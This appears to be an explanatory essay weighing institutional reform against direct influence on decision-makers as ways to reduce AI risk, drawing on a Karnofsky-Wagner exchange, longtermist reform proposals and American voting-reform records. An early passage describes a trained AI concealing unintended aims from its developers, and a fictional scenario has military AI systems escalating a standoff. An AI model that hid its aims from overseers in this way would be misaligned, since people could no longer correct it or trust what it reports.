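# Institutional reform or direct influence on decision-makers: which is the better route to reducing AI risk?

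## What are the two routes, and how did the dispute begin?

Institutional reform and direct influence are two strategies for reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Reformers try to improve how societies make decisions in general, through changes such as new voting systems or better forecasting, in the hope that a better-governed society will also handle AI better. Those who prefer direct influence ask people who already hold power in governments and AI companies to make particular decisions about AI. The two camps mostly agree about the danger but disagree about whether existing institutions can deal with it and whether there is time to build better ones.

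AI risk here means a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one in which people permanently lose control of AI systems. It does not include job losses or biased hiring software. Much of the worry comes from how these systems are made. Developers train modern AI systems by trial and error, rewarding behaviour they like and penalising behaviour they don't, rather than writing out the behaviour line by line. A system trained this way could end up with aims its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment, and the penalties could teach it to conceal those aims rather than drop them. How likely this is remains disputed, but the choice between the two routes matters to anyone who thinks it likely enough to deserve some effort.

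### What each route tries to change

Institutional reform means changing the rules, bodies or information a society uses to make decisions, whatever it then decides. For example, a city might adopt approval voting, which lets voters approve any number of candidates and elects the one with the most approvals. A ministry might set up a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Officials can read a contract's price as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a major AI accident trades at 20 cents, the traders collectively think the chance of one is about 20%.

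Neither of these reforms specifies what to do about AI. The city might elect a council with no interest in the subject. The market price might settle at 1 cent and reassure the officials whom campaigners wanted to alarm. Reformers aim to improve the process and then have to accept its results, including ones like these.

Direct influence means seeking particular decisions on AI under the existing rules, by persuading those in office or helping to elect others. A campaigner who asks members of parliament to vote for a licensing law for AI developers is using direct influence, and so is an adviser who persuades an AI company not to release a system that has failed a safety test.

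Helping to elect a candidate who promises to regulate AI counts as direct influence, even though it changes who governs, because it leaves the electoral rules, the powers of the office and the information that reaches it unchanged. Lobbying for a new AI safety agency is harder to classify. The method is direct influence, but the result is a reform, since the agency will decide many questions that the lobbyists never raised. The distinction also applies within companies, where persuading a chief executive to delay one product is direct influence, while rewriting the company's charter so that its board may put safety ahead of profit is reform.

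Like the safety agency, almost every reform needs the consent of somebody who holds power under the old rules, whether a legislature, a city's voters or a board. Reformers who think existing institutions are incompetent still need those institutions to approve their reforms.

### Timelines and lead times

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as the ability to do all the work of a human scientist. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution. For example, a forecaster might give a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2100, leaving a 10% chance that it happens later or never.

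A project's lead time runs from its start to its first effect on decisions about AI, which may come long after its first victory. Suppose campaigners win approval voting in one city within two years. Larger jurisdictions still have to copy it, hold elections under it and seat the winners, who then have to face a question about AI. If all this takes twenty years from a start in 2026, the reform begins to matter in 2046, and the imaginary forecaster above puts the odds at better than even that the capability will have arrived by then. Timeline mismatch is the objection that a reform's lead time is longer than the time left before the decisive choices about AI. Direct influence has a lead time too, since laws need drafting, votes and enforcement, but its supporters expect it to be much shorter.

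### Wagner's question and Karnofsky's answer

A short exchange on an online forum compared the two routes. On 22 December 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted an essay called "Racing through a minefield". It was about what he called the deployment problem, which is what a company should do if it is about to build extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. The title refers to a race in which every runner wants to be ahead but a single mine can kill them all. The company may cause a disaster if it hurries, but if it holds back, a less careful rival may cause one instead.

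Karnofsky listed things that careful companies and governments might do about this, and argued that ordinary commercial incentives would not produce them. For instance, two rival companies might both prefer to slow down but need a formal deal or even a merger before either dared to, which could violate antitrust law. Governments might have to watch for dangerous AI projects around the world and stop them, perhaps with limited information. Much therefore depended on whether the people in charge understood the risk and would accept a smaller chance of winning the race. He thought the world was very far from that point.

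One of the post's two comments on the forum came from Jackson Wagner, an engineer in satellite navigation who also writes about effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time). Responding to the part about governments and companies, he said that he sometimes despaired of society's "civilizational adequacy", its basic competence to carry out measures like these. Some people who shared his pessimism had concluded that the best hope was to get AI right early, while a single company still controlled it. Wagner thought this was a mistake, because a second plan would be needed if the first one failed. If incompetent institutions were the problem, he suggested building more competent ones. He thought prediction markets might spread common knowledge of the danger sooner and, more ambitiously, might help governments pick good policies quickly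 and avoid floundering as they had over covid-19.

He also raised the main objection to his own proposal. Advanced AI might come soon, while such ideas could need decades to grow from small experiments into something that shaped national decisions. He still wanted them in the portfolio of approaches, at least for scenarios in which advanced AI arrives in the second half of the century or later. He asked Karnofsky whether the idea was too indirect compared with influencing existing decision-makers, whether it was too slow, whether prediction markets and the other proposals weren't promising enough, or whether political opposition was too strong.

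Karnofsky replied that better institutions were a good goal and that some of the work excited him, but he gave two reasons for not concentrating on it. He thought the mismatch of timelines was a big problem. He also thought it was very hard to identify reforms that would improve all decision-making, because the long-run effects of something like a new voting system are hard to predict as circumstances change.

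These reasons are independent. Timeline mismatch is no longer a good objection if AI is slow to arrive, but unpredictability still is, because a reformer with a century to spare would still have to explain why approval voting should lead to wiser decisions about AI in particular. The possible harms also differ, since a reform that arrives too late is wasted effort, whereas one with unforeseen effects could leave the world in a worse position than before.

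Wagner wanted to improve institutions first and trust them to find the right measures. Karnofsky wanted to reverse that order by first establishing which measures would most reduce the biggest risks, and only then asking which institutional changes would help the world evaluate and adopt those measures. That was why he was working on safety standards and on "nearcasting", his term for planning as though advanced AI will arrive soon in a world much like today's. He still saw a possible role for institutional reform, but a much narrower one than Wagner had in mind.

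He did not take up the question about political opposition, and Wagner had no settled answer. Elsewhere Wagner wondered why, if prediction markets are so useful, no country had embraced them. Perhaps a global elite copies the same policies everywhere, or people dislike a device that holds leaders to their word. Perhaps nearly all the advocates live in the United States and other English-speaking countries, and nobody has made the case properly in Taiwan or Singapore. Or governments may just often fail to do sensible things. The explanation matters because a few well-funded advocacy groups could fix a lack of advocates but could do little about a universal human aversion.

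### Inside existing institutions or outside them

Wagner's question grew out of an older complaint about how effective altruists approached "improving institutional decision-making." They had for some time treated it as a field of its own, and in his view the phrase had come to mean seeking influence inside existing institutions. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, a prize-winning scenario in which better-governed states bring AI under control, argued that the field focused too much on capturing the "commanding heights" of prestigious bodies and reforming them from within. He thought this work was good but incomplete.

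What he wanted was a second programme alongside it, devoted to trying out new forms of government from the outside. His candidates included:

- charter cities, which are new cities with their own partly separate laws;
- liquid democracy, in which people may either vote on an issue themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust;
- futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that elected bodies should set a society's goals and prediction markets should choose the policies most likely to meet them.

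Funders would back many such experiments, expecting most to fail and hoping that other places would copy the successes in time to matter for AI. This partly addresses Karnofsky's worry about unpredictable effects, since nobody has to know in advance which design will work. But while observers could learn from a charter city whether its courts are quick or its permits cheap, they would learn much less about how a national government built on the same lines would treat a dangerous AI project.

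A reader challenged Wagner's description of the field when he complained, in another discussion, about money going to feeble bills on behalf of future generations. The reader asked what money he meant, and pointed out that effective altruists had created the forecasting site Metaculus and helped to pay for Manifold, a prediction-market site. Wagner conceded that no huge effort was going into the bills, but maintained that the movement used forecasting to answer its own questions and had little ambition to make markets the usual way for a society to settle important ones. He offered no spending figures, so his complaint is better evidence of his own priorities than of how funders had divided their money. In January 2023 a reader of the scenario referred him to Vaintrob's 2021 essay "Issues with Futarchy", and quoted its view that effective altruists should not spend resources on promoting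 futarchy.

Wagner's distinction between inside and outside also differs from the one between direct influence and reform. A law that requires ministers to weigh the interests of future generations is a reform, even if insiders draft it and get it passed through ordinary lobbying. Wagner objected mainly to cautious reform and wanted bolder kinds.

Others defend institution-building without advocating futarchy or charter cities. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney observes that many disagreements over AI policy are really about which AI future is coming. Since nobody can settle that in advance, he thinks the most useful step is to build institutions, inside and outside government, that can adapt to new evidence.

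The campaign group ControlAI takes the opposite approach in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. It proposes to design policies against the development of superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined) and then persuade every relevant person, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, to take a stance on them. The group relies on existing democratic institutions, and considers it a massive failure of civic engagement that nobody has genuinely tried this before.

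Wagner looks at the same governments and sees machinery that failed an easier test during the pandemic. Which of them is nearer the truth is partly a matter of record, and a comparison of the two routes turns on five quantities:

1. Lead time, as defined above.
2. The chance of adoption, which is the probability that those with the power to grant a change will grant it.
3. The direction of the effect, which is whether the change makes decisions about AI better or worse. Karnofsky's doubt about voting systems belongs here, but a campaign for a law can go wrong as well, for example if the law hampers careful developers and leaves careless ones alone.
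4. The size of the effect. A new voting system could touch thousands of decisions and barely move the few that matter for AI, while a single rule for the leading AI companies could bear on those few and nothing else.
5. Durability, which is how long a gain lasts before somebody repeals, weakens or ignores it.

A project's lead time and durability determine the years in which it can do good. Suppose a campaign wins a law after two years and a new government repeals it four years later. The law can affect only choices made between year two and year six. A voting reform that takes fifteen years to reach national politics and then lasts for fifty can affect choices over a much longer period, but it can't affect a choice that governments face in year five.

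## Why might better institutions lower AI risk?

A reform that takes fifteen years to reach national politics is worth starting only if better-governed countries would handle AI better. The case that they would depends on four claims:

1. Present institutions handle foreseeable risks badly.
2. Part of the reason is their design.
3. A better design would improve many decisions at once, including some that nobody can yet specify.
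4. The size of AI risk depends on decisions like these.

The case fails if any of the four premises is false. For instance, if governments mishandle risks mainly because the risks are hard to handle, or because voters don't care about them, redesigning the government won't help much.

### What covid-19 showed

Wagner's main evidence of incompetence is the response to covid-19. He relies on the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who regarded the pandemic as an unusually easy test. Respected people had warned of one for decades, there were famous precedents, and preparation would have cost little. The virus spread slowly enough for governments to watch case counts rise for almost half a year. Cheap measures such as contact tracing and home-made masks could have stopped it, and did in some places, but most of the world failed. Gwern concluded that an AI catastrophe would be hard to prevent because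 it would offer none of these advantages, and that institutions would need several decades to react.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, makes a milder version of this argument in its *Longtermist institutional reform report*. Britain was supposedly among the best-prepared countries but did worse than people had hoped, which the charity counts as a single disheartening data point. The British case is also a problem for reformers, because if specialists couldn't tell beforehand which governments would cope, it is hard to be confident that anyone can design one that will.

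The successes don't clearly favour new institutional designs either. Taiwan and New Zealand had very few Covid deaths in 2020 with elected parliaments and ordinary health ministries, though they also had the advantage of being islands. Moderna delivered its first vaccine vials to American government scientists in February 2020, and regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Those ten months can be seen as a delay or, since new vaccines had usually taken years, as fast progress.

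AI differs from covid in some ways that could make it harder to control and others that could make it easier. Governments could count covid deaths, but researchers still disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, and there may be no half-year of rising numbers to settle the question. Unlike the virus, the AI that a regulator would restrict also makes money for its developers. But controlling a pandemic takes the cooperation of every household, while stopping a dangerous AI project would mean dealing with a few companies that need scarce chips and enormous data centres. Covid-19 is good evidence that clear warnings don't guarantee preparation, but much weaker evidence about whether governments could restrain a handful of companies once they had decided to.

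### Why governments look only a few years ahead

A bad record doesn't show that an institution's design is to blame. To argue that it is, reformers often cite *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, in which the philosophers John and MacAskill observe that elected officials usually plan only two to five years ahead. John and MacAskill sort the causes of this short-termism into epistemic, motivational and institutional ones.

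Epistemic causes are gaps and errors in what officials know. Even well-meaning officials discount distant, uncertain benefits, and many save effort by repeating whatever worked recently. John and MacAskill suggest that decision-makers may have done this in 2020 by assuming that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS, instead of forecasting from its own infectiousness and death rate. An official who assumes that next year's AI systems will be about as dangerous as this year's may be making the same mistake.

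Motivational causes concern what officials want. People tend to prefer benefits sooner, and they favour their families and communities over people not yet born. A minister might fully understand a warning about an AI system and still approve the system because the investment will bring jobs to her constituency this year.

Even well-informed and well-motivated officials can fail to reduce AI risk because of the institutions they work in. Elections reward visible benefits, parties depend on firms that focus on the short term, and governments struggle to bind their successors. For example, if a legislator requires AI developers to run long safety tests, the developers will complain before the next election, but nobody will see the accident that the tests prevented. Some companies may delay complying in the hope that the next government repeals the law.

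John and MacAskill propose four reforms:

1. Research institutes inside government would publish regular reports on long-term trends and the expected effects of policies.
2. A futures assembly, which is a permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people, would advise the government on behalf of future generations.
3. Posterity impact statements would set out the long-run effects of any bill that matters beyond the usual two to four years.
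4. An upper house devoted to future generations would have to approve every law.

They think governments could adopt the research institutes, assemblies and impact statements right away. The upper house is speculative, and they expect it to need a culture more focused on the long term than any modern nation has. They prefer to start with advisory bodies because more powerful bodies in Hungary and Israel lasted only about five years.

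This diagnosis is mostly about the neglect of people who will live centuries from now, so it applies less well to AI, which threatens people who can already vote. If a catastrophe is plausible within ten years, even voters who don't care about future generations have a selfish reason to want it prevented. Indifference to future generations then explains less of a government's inaction, though ignorance and electoral pressure can still explain some of it. The diagnosis fits best if dangerous AI is decades away, in which case reforms would also have time to work.

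In *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that officials who rely on past experience are biased. He calls this reliance a reasonable political philosophy that has had some successes. He argues that people who vaguely trusted humanity to feed itself in the twentieth century were right, while those with elaborate reasons to expect famine inspired coercive population control in India and China. He also recalls that experts in the 1970s commonly expected oil production to peak by the 1990s. He thinks a government institute for the long term would have recommended stockpiling foreign oil, and that the poorest people would have ended up unable to afford transport or heating.

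One reader objected that this was hindsight, since new varieties of wheat and rice averted the famine and nobody could have counted on them in advance. That seems right, but Patel's examples still count against the assumption that an official forecasting body improves decisions. Such a body makes one group's forecast more influential, which is good only if the forecast is better than what officials would otherwise have believed. Experts disagree about whether AI is unlike earlier technologies, and if it is, past experience is a poor guide.

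*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) raises a different challenge, arguing that people concerned with the far future underrate ordinary markets and democracy. Marx identified real problems in early industrial economies, such as downward pressure on wages, but wrongly predicted a crisis that would require a new kind of society. He failed to foresee responses such as the welfare state, which nobody could have planned in detail. Existing institutions might likewise develop responses to AI that nobody can now describe. Reformers also want institutions that can deal with unforeseen problems, but Goldstein and Salib think liberal societies already have them.

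Goldstein and Salib's historical evidence is weaker for a sudden catastrophe than for the slow troubles of industrialisation. Democracies took generations to build welfare states, and they could correct their mistakes because society survived them. Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to require new institutional designs, perhaps radical ones, since AI voters that could easily multiply might break an electoral system. They oppose replacing markets and democracy, but much of what reformers propose would only add to them.

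### Many decisions at once

Nobody in 2026 can write the right rule for an AI system of 2045, but a better institution could work on the problem when it arrives. This is the main attraction of what *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) calls broad reform, as opposed to targeted reform.

A small improvement to many decisions can do more good than a large improvement to one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments must get several separate decisions about AI right to avoid a catastrophe, and have a 60% chance with each. A reform that raises each chance to 65% multiplies the overall probability of success by about 1.08 per decision. A campaign that raises the chance to 90% on one decision multiplies the overall probability by 1.5. The reform therefore does more good only if there are six or more decisions.

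The calculation assumes that the improvement reaches decisions about AI. A reform could easily improve housing policy but leave AI policy unchanged, and its multiplier would then be 1 however many decisions there were. Founders Pledge is sympathetic to reform but says it is unsure how much the supposed causes of short-termism contribute to it, how much damage short-termism does, and whether removing the causes would change policy.

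Wagner and Karnofsky agree that AI risk depends on public decisions. Those decisions would matter much less if one careful company could get AI right first and hold back everyone else, but Wagner points out that this strategy may work less well if AI improves gradually and many companies and countries have it at the same time.

### Wagner's road to 2045

Wagner's scenario shows how he thinks better government could lead to safer AI. He wrote it for the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible and hopeful futures. Another entrant's account, dw2's *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (2022), lists the rules. By 2045, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) had to have existed for at least five years, without a major war or other global catastrophe, and the future had to look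 bright. Because the competition required a happy ending, the scenario is no evidence that better government would produce one.

The story starts in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate administrative work with AI. Most provinces make mild changes. A few let economic models adjust tax rates, use AI research assistants to weigh the costs and benefits of policies, or combine AI with prediction markets. These experiments go better than expected, and governments elsewhere begin competing to govern well. The United States ends up with a form of futarchy, in which Congress decides how to weight measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP in a single index, instead of passing laws directly. Traders forecast whether a proposed law would raise the index, and if they think it would, the law passes automatically, subject to a few basic limits.

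In one scenario, governments take over most of the leading AI laboratories in the 2030s, and armed forces rush to adopt AI without enough concern for misalignment. Then, in 2038, Chinese and American military AI systems around the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, and each side's moves provoke the other's. For about a day each country believes that the other is invading, until high-level talks end the panic. This "Flash Crash War" frightens leaders and the public into taking the dangers of AI seriously, even though misalignment didn't cause it. Prediction-market traders and AI-assisted analysts quickly conclude that governments must find a way to prevent misalignment.

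In 2040, a few years before anyone finds a design for truly superhuman AI, the superpowers adopt a treaty called the Delhi Accords. They merge the top AI projects into one international research programme, suppress advanced work outside it and control the supply of chips.

Wagner's argument depends mostly on what happens after 2038. By then governments have been improving for over a decade but still neglect alignment, and it takes an accident to change their priorities. The new institutions contribute a quick and sensible response to the accident, so their value depends on how much worse ordinary governments would have responded. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a partial precedent. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed with Britain to ban most nuclear tests, all with conventional institutions. But the two superpowers also kept building warheads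 for decades. Wagner's argument requires better-governed countries to do much more than that after a similar scare.

Wagner's argument also depends on the accident happening in time and being alarming but survivable, which no voting system or market can arrange. Rivals must then keep the treaty, and Wagner thinks they would because the far future will be too strange for any country to know what winning would mean. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. But real governments may think they have a clearer idea of what winning would mean.

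Futarchy struggles especially with the worst outcomes, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Traders would have little reason to price that risk correctly, although they could still bet on smaller accidents.

If each step in Wagner's story (the spread of good government, the timely accident, the wise response and the lasting treaty) had an even chance, given the ones before, the whole sequence would happen about one time in sixteen. Better government could still help in ways the story leaves out, so this isn't an estimate of the value of reform. Wagner called the story the most realistic one he could tell under unrealistic constraints, and said the real world probably wouldn't be so lucky. He also wrote that work on governance might be very helpful by 2070 but not by 2030.

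### Competent at what?

A better-run institution can be more dangerous than a badly run one. The Effective Institutions Project, which studies how to improve the decisions of powerful organisations, distinguishes an institution's aims from its skill in achieving them, and warns that greater skill can benefit the institution and harm everyone else. *Improving Institutional Decision-making*, a research guide for students from Effective Thesis, describes the opposite case, in which a well-meaning institution does damage through poor judgment.

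The obvious worry with AI is that better institutions could help a government that wants to win a race. Suppose a defence ministry is trying to field a powerful AI system before a foreign rival does. It uses prediction markets to forecast which projects will finish first, and better purchasing rules cut two years from the schedule. A less competent ministry would have been slower, and everyone might have been safer. Something like this happens in Wagner's own scenario, where armies rush to adopt AI while civilian government keeps improving.

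Reformers can reply that a competent government would realise the race might kill its own citizens. Realising this would help if the government was racing out of ignorance, but two well-informed governments may race anyway. Suppose each country adds five percentage points to the risk of a shared catastrophe by racing, and each would accept a seven-point risk to gain a lead or avoid falling behind. Each is then better off racing whatever the other does. Together they add ten points of risk, and both would have preferred that neither had raced. More accurate forecasts wouldn't change either country's choice, but a treaty might if each could check that the other was keeping it.

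So it matters whether a reform improves a government's competence or its aims. Prediction markets and research institutes mostly improve competence. A futures assembly or an upper house for future generations is meant to change the aims, while futarchy is designed to leave them to elected politicians.

An institution's stated aims can also mislead. The Effective Institutions Project suggests that when there is deep cynicism about the official mission, reformers may do better to treat what the institution actually does as its real goal. If an AI company says it values safety but cuts its testing whenever a competitor launches a product, better management would probably help it cut the testing faster.

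### Would new bodies escape the old incentives?

Reforms aimed at the right goals still need people to run them, and those people have interests of their own. Public-choice theory starts from this assumption, treating officials and voters as responding to incentives much as buyers and sellers do. In July 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel pressed John and MacAskill on this point on his blog, asking why new bodies should be immune if elections and lobbying spoil the existing ones.

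He asked how vested interests would try to capture the research institutes, and what would stop them. He also asked why members of a futures assembly would serve future citizens merely because their mandate required it, without enforcement or feedback. He wondered whether impact statements would do more to delay projects than to improve them.

John replied that professional associations could choose the researchers or officials could draw them by lot, and that frequent turnover would make corruption harder. He said most people already care somewhat about the future, so the assembly wasn't meant to create that motivation. Members who never face an election or raise campaign money are, in his view, freer to act on that concern. He found the question about impact statements the trickiest and was still unsure how to prevent obstruction.

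His answer about researchers looks weak for AI, because many of the qualified people work for AI companies, used to, or would like to, and they would bring those interests into a professional association. His argument about the assembly is stronger, since members who don't need donations are free of one real pressure. But members may still have little reason to work hard, and the staff and experts who brief them could have a lot of influence.

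In a later chapter, John tries to supply the missing incentive by proposing an assembly of randomly selected members who would be rewarded in the future according to how well they had promoted the welfare of future generations. He and MacAskill had already suggested something similar for their upper house, whose members' pensions would depend on results decades later. In one version, a later house sets the pensions, knowing that its own successors will judge it in turn. This gives members a reason to try, but it relies on every later house to judge fairly. It also suits slow dangers better than fast ones, because members already want to survive a catastrophe in 2035, and a pension due in 2060 adds very little to that motive.

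*Representing future generations in the political process* raises a more basic doubt. If people care enough about the future to set up special bodies, the bodies are unnecessary, and if they don't care, they won't agree to set them up. A reader answered that the same reasoning would have counted against votes for women and laws against discrimination. The comparison is imperfect because future people, unlike women seeking the vote, can't campaign. But many of the people at risk from AI are alive now and can. Their concern may also come and go, and a safety agency created soon after an accident could still be inspecting laboratories after most voters have lost interest.

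## How fast do new voting systems spread, and what do they change?

Voting reform has a longer record than prediction markets or charter cities. Campaigners have won new voting systems, seen them used and sometimes seen them repealed, so we can check how long reform takes and what it changes. Most recent campaigns have been American. They aim to replace plurality voting, in which each voter picks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins.

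Suppose 100 voters choose among three candidates. Forty back A, 35 back B and 25 back C. Under plurality voting, A wins even if the other 60 voters all rank A last. Under approval voting, C's supporters can approve B as well as C. If at least six of them do, and everyone else approves only their favourite, B wins with at least 41 approvals to A's 40.

Ranked-choice voting, also known as instant-runoff voting, can produce the same winner. Voters rank the candidates, and if nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out and that candidate's ballots pass to each voter's next choice. Here C drops out, and if all of C's supporters ranked B second, B beats A by 60 to 40.

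The two systems can also elect different winners. Suppose 20 of A's supporters and 20 of B's also find C acceptable. If they all approve C on an approval ballot, C wins with 65 approvals. Under ranked-choice voting, C is still eliminated first, because a ballot's lower choices don't count until its favourite has been eliminated.

### From a new ballot to safer AI

For a new voting system to reduce AI risk, four things have to happen:

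1. Some jurisdiction adopts it.
2. Different candidates win, or the same candidates campaign and govern differently.
3. The people in office pass different laws.
4. Those laws make an AI catastrophe less likely.

The evidence is good for the first step, mixed for the second, thin for the third and almost non-existent for the fourth.

Founders Pledge's *Medium Investigation*, based on about fifteen days' research around the start of 2021, describes a similar chain of effects, in which candidates who need wider support to win have a reason to serve more of the public, and policy improves across the board as a result. The two researchers called this illustrative and speculative. They were about 60% confident that institutional structure is a major reason some governments' policies turn out better than others'. They also pointed out that voters are often poorly informed, so a system that represents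 them more faithfully won't necessarily make better decisions.

Karnofsky's doubt about voting systems applies to the example of the 100 voters. The reform gives the seat to B instead of A, which helps if B supports safety tests for AI developers and A opposes them, but does harm if their positions are reversed. The first case might be more common if most voters favour caution about AI and plurality voting stops them from electing candidates who agree, but that depends on public opinion, which could change.

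### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, adopted approval voting through a ballot initiative in 2018 and used it in three elections. Under the old system, candidates in crowded races had won seats on the city commission with small shares of the vote, according to Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025). In *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, Gall (2025) counts it as an improvement that winners went from about 17% of the vote in 2018 to about 45% support in 2024. But these percentages measure different things, and when voters can approve as many candidates as they like, winners' percentages tend to rise even if nobody's opinion of them has changed.

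State legislators disliked approval voting. According to American Experiment's *North Dakota set to ban ranked-choice and approval voting*, the governor vetoed a bill to ban it in 2023, but his successor, Kelly Armstrong, supported a ban. Armstrong signed one on 16 April 2025. The new law also banned ranked-choice voting, which no city in the state used, and amended the home-rule powers of counties and cities. It ended approval voting in Fargo less than seven years after the city adopted it, and Fargo's voters had no say in the decision.

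St. Louis voters adopted approval voting in November 2020, with about 68% in favor, and the city first used it four months later. It applies to a non-partisan primary, from which the top two candidates advance to an ordinary run-off. In the first mayoral primary, 57% of voters approved of Tishaura Jones and 46% approved of Cara Spencer, and Jones won the run-off. Four years later, Spencer came first in the primary and went on to defeat Jones, the incumbent. Two mayoral contests are too few to tell whether approval voting led to better government.

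In 2024 Missouri's voters passed a constitutional amendment that bans ranked-choice voting and generally limits voters to one vote per office. An exception for existing non-partisan city elections let St. Louis keep its system, but other places in Missouri could no longer copy it, which is nearly as bad as repeal for reformers who hope a successful local experiment will spread.

### Ranked-choice voting in cities and states

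Ranked-choice voting has spread much further. In *A big night for ranked choice voting*, an account from the advocacy group FairVote, Sumpter (2026) says that ten American cities used it in 2016. She expected the total to pass 50 cities, counties and states, with over 17 million inhabitants, after the elections of November 2026. FairVote has campaigned since 1992, and after a decade of rapid growth the system would reach about 5% of the country's population.

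City campaigns usually win once they reach the ballot. In November 2026, voters in Longmont, Colorado, adopted the system and voters in Honolulu rejected it. In Irvine, California, the campaign declared victory with 52%, and the city is to use the system from 2028. By Sumpter's count, a win in Irvine would bring the record to 36 victories in the last 38 city ballot measures. But campaigners choose which cities to target, and this record leaves out attempts that never reached the ballot.

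Voters in statewide elections have been much less receptive. In 2024 campaigners put ranked-choice voting or new kinds of primary election on the ballot in several states and Washington, D.C., and won only in D.C. Early counts in Reason's *Ranked Choice Voting Initiatives Massively Fail* (2024) showed measures losing by 69% to 31% in Idaho, 55% to 45% in Colorado and 54% to 46% in Nevada. The Nevada result was particularly discouraging for reformers because, as IGPA's *Report Explores Partisan Preferences Toward Ranked Choice Voting* notes, voters there had approved the change in 2022. Nevada requires voters to approve a constitutional amendment twice, and they rejected this one the second time.

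Many of these measures would also have replaced party primaries with a single primary open to every candidate. That change may have hurt the measures, since it gave both major parties a reason to object. In 2026, Massachusetts voters rejected a new primary system that didn't involve ranked ballots.

State legislatures have been banning ranked-choice voting. No state had a ban before 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *More states banned ranked-choice voting in 2024 than any other year* (2024). Florida and Tennessee passed the first two that year, followed by three more states in 2023, six in 2024 and six in 2025. Indiana and then Ohio brought the total to 19 by March 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting* (2026). Republicans controlled the legislatures of the first ten states to pass bans. Once one party regards a reform as a threat,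 it is much harder to present that reform as a neutral improvement, even if it began as one.

Courts can limit a reform too. Maine's voters adopted ranked-choice voting in 2016, and the state began using it in congressional elections in 2018. A later bill would have extended it to general elections for state offices. Bloomberg Law's *Maine Supreme Court Rules Against Expanded Ranked-Choice Voting* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the state's highest court advised that the bill would violate the state constitution, which awards those offices to the candidate with a plurality of votes.

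### The cost of keeping a reform

The hardest-fought case is Alaska, where voters adopted open primaries and ranked-choice general elections in 2020 with 50.6% of the vote. The top four primary candidates, whatever their party, advance to the general election, where voters rank them.

Opponents of Alaska's ranked choice voting put repeal on the ballot in 2024 and lost by 743 votes out of more than 340,000. Defenders had raised nearly $14 million and outspent them by 100 to one, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska's ranked choice repeal measure fails by 664 votes* (2024), whose headline gives the margin before the recount. Opponents tried again in 2026, this time with support from President Trump and money from Elon Musk. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that they lost by 54% to 46%.

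By late October of that year, the defenders had raised $10.4 million and the repeal campaign nearly $2.6 million, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026). The defenders' fundraising advantage had fallen from 100 to one to four to one, yet they won by a much larger margin than before. Alaskans may have grown used to the system, but two votes are too few to tell.

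Defending the reform has cost at least $24 million in a state of about 740,000 people. Founders Pledge had estimated that winning a voting reform costs roughly $2 million to $10 million, basing the upper end on past state campaigns for ranked-choice voting. A donor who budgets only for winning the reform may therefore be planning for less than half of the total cost.

The charity's researchers were 90% confident that fewer than half of attempts to change a voting system succeed, and 50% confident that no more than a fifth do. Their two main reasons were that the politicians who could change the rules owe their seats to the existing ones, and that reformers disagree about what should replace them. Canada's Liberals promised a new voting system, won an election under the old one and then dropped the promise, saying there was no consensus on an alternative. In the United States, FairVote promotes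 ranked-choice voting while the Center for Election Science promotes approval voting, and the Center's director has complained that each victory for ranked-choice voting can close off a place to approval voting.

### New Zealand's change of system

New Zealand changed how it elects its whole parliament, which is closer to the kind of reform that could affect national AI policy. Under its old system of plurality voting in single-member districts, the Labour Party won more votes than the National Party but fewer seats in both 1978 and 1981. A Labour government set up a royal commission in 1985.

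The commission reported in December 1986 and recommended mixed-member proportional representation. Under this system, each voter has one vote for a local member and another for a party, and the party votes decide each party's overall share of the seats. Neither major party was eager to adopt it. The prime minister, David Lange, promised a referendum during a televised debate in 1987, apparently because he had misread his notes, but his government didn't hold one.

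The National Party won the 1990 election after also promising a referendum. In a first, non-binding vote in September 1992, about 85% of voters wanted to change the system and about 70% chose the commission's preferred system from the alternatives. A binding vote in November 1993 was much closer, with 54% in favour. The first election under the new rules took place in October 1996, nearly ten years after the report and more than eleven after the commission began work.

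The reform has lasted. New Zealanders voted again in 2011, and about 58% chose to keep it. But reformers there had several advantages. The country has a single national parliament with one chamber, so they didn't have to win over dozens of states. Voters were also angry with both main parties over years of rapid economic change, which made them more willing to ignore the politicians' advice.

### Do different people win?

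In two of Alaska's ranked-choice elections for the US House, the candidate who led on first choices also won after votes for eliminated candidates were transferred. In the 2022 special election, the Democrat Mary Peltola led with 40.2% of first choices, ahead of the Republicans Sarah Palin (31.2%) and Nick Begich (28.5%). Begich was eliminated, and only about half of his voters had ranked Palin second, so Peltola won with 51.5%, according to Reason's *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin* (2024). In 2024, Begich led with 48.6% of first choices and beat Peltola with 51.3% after transfers.

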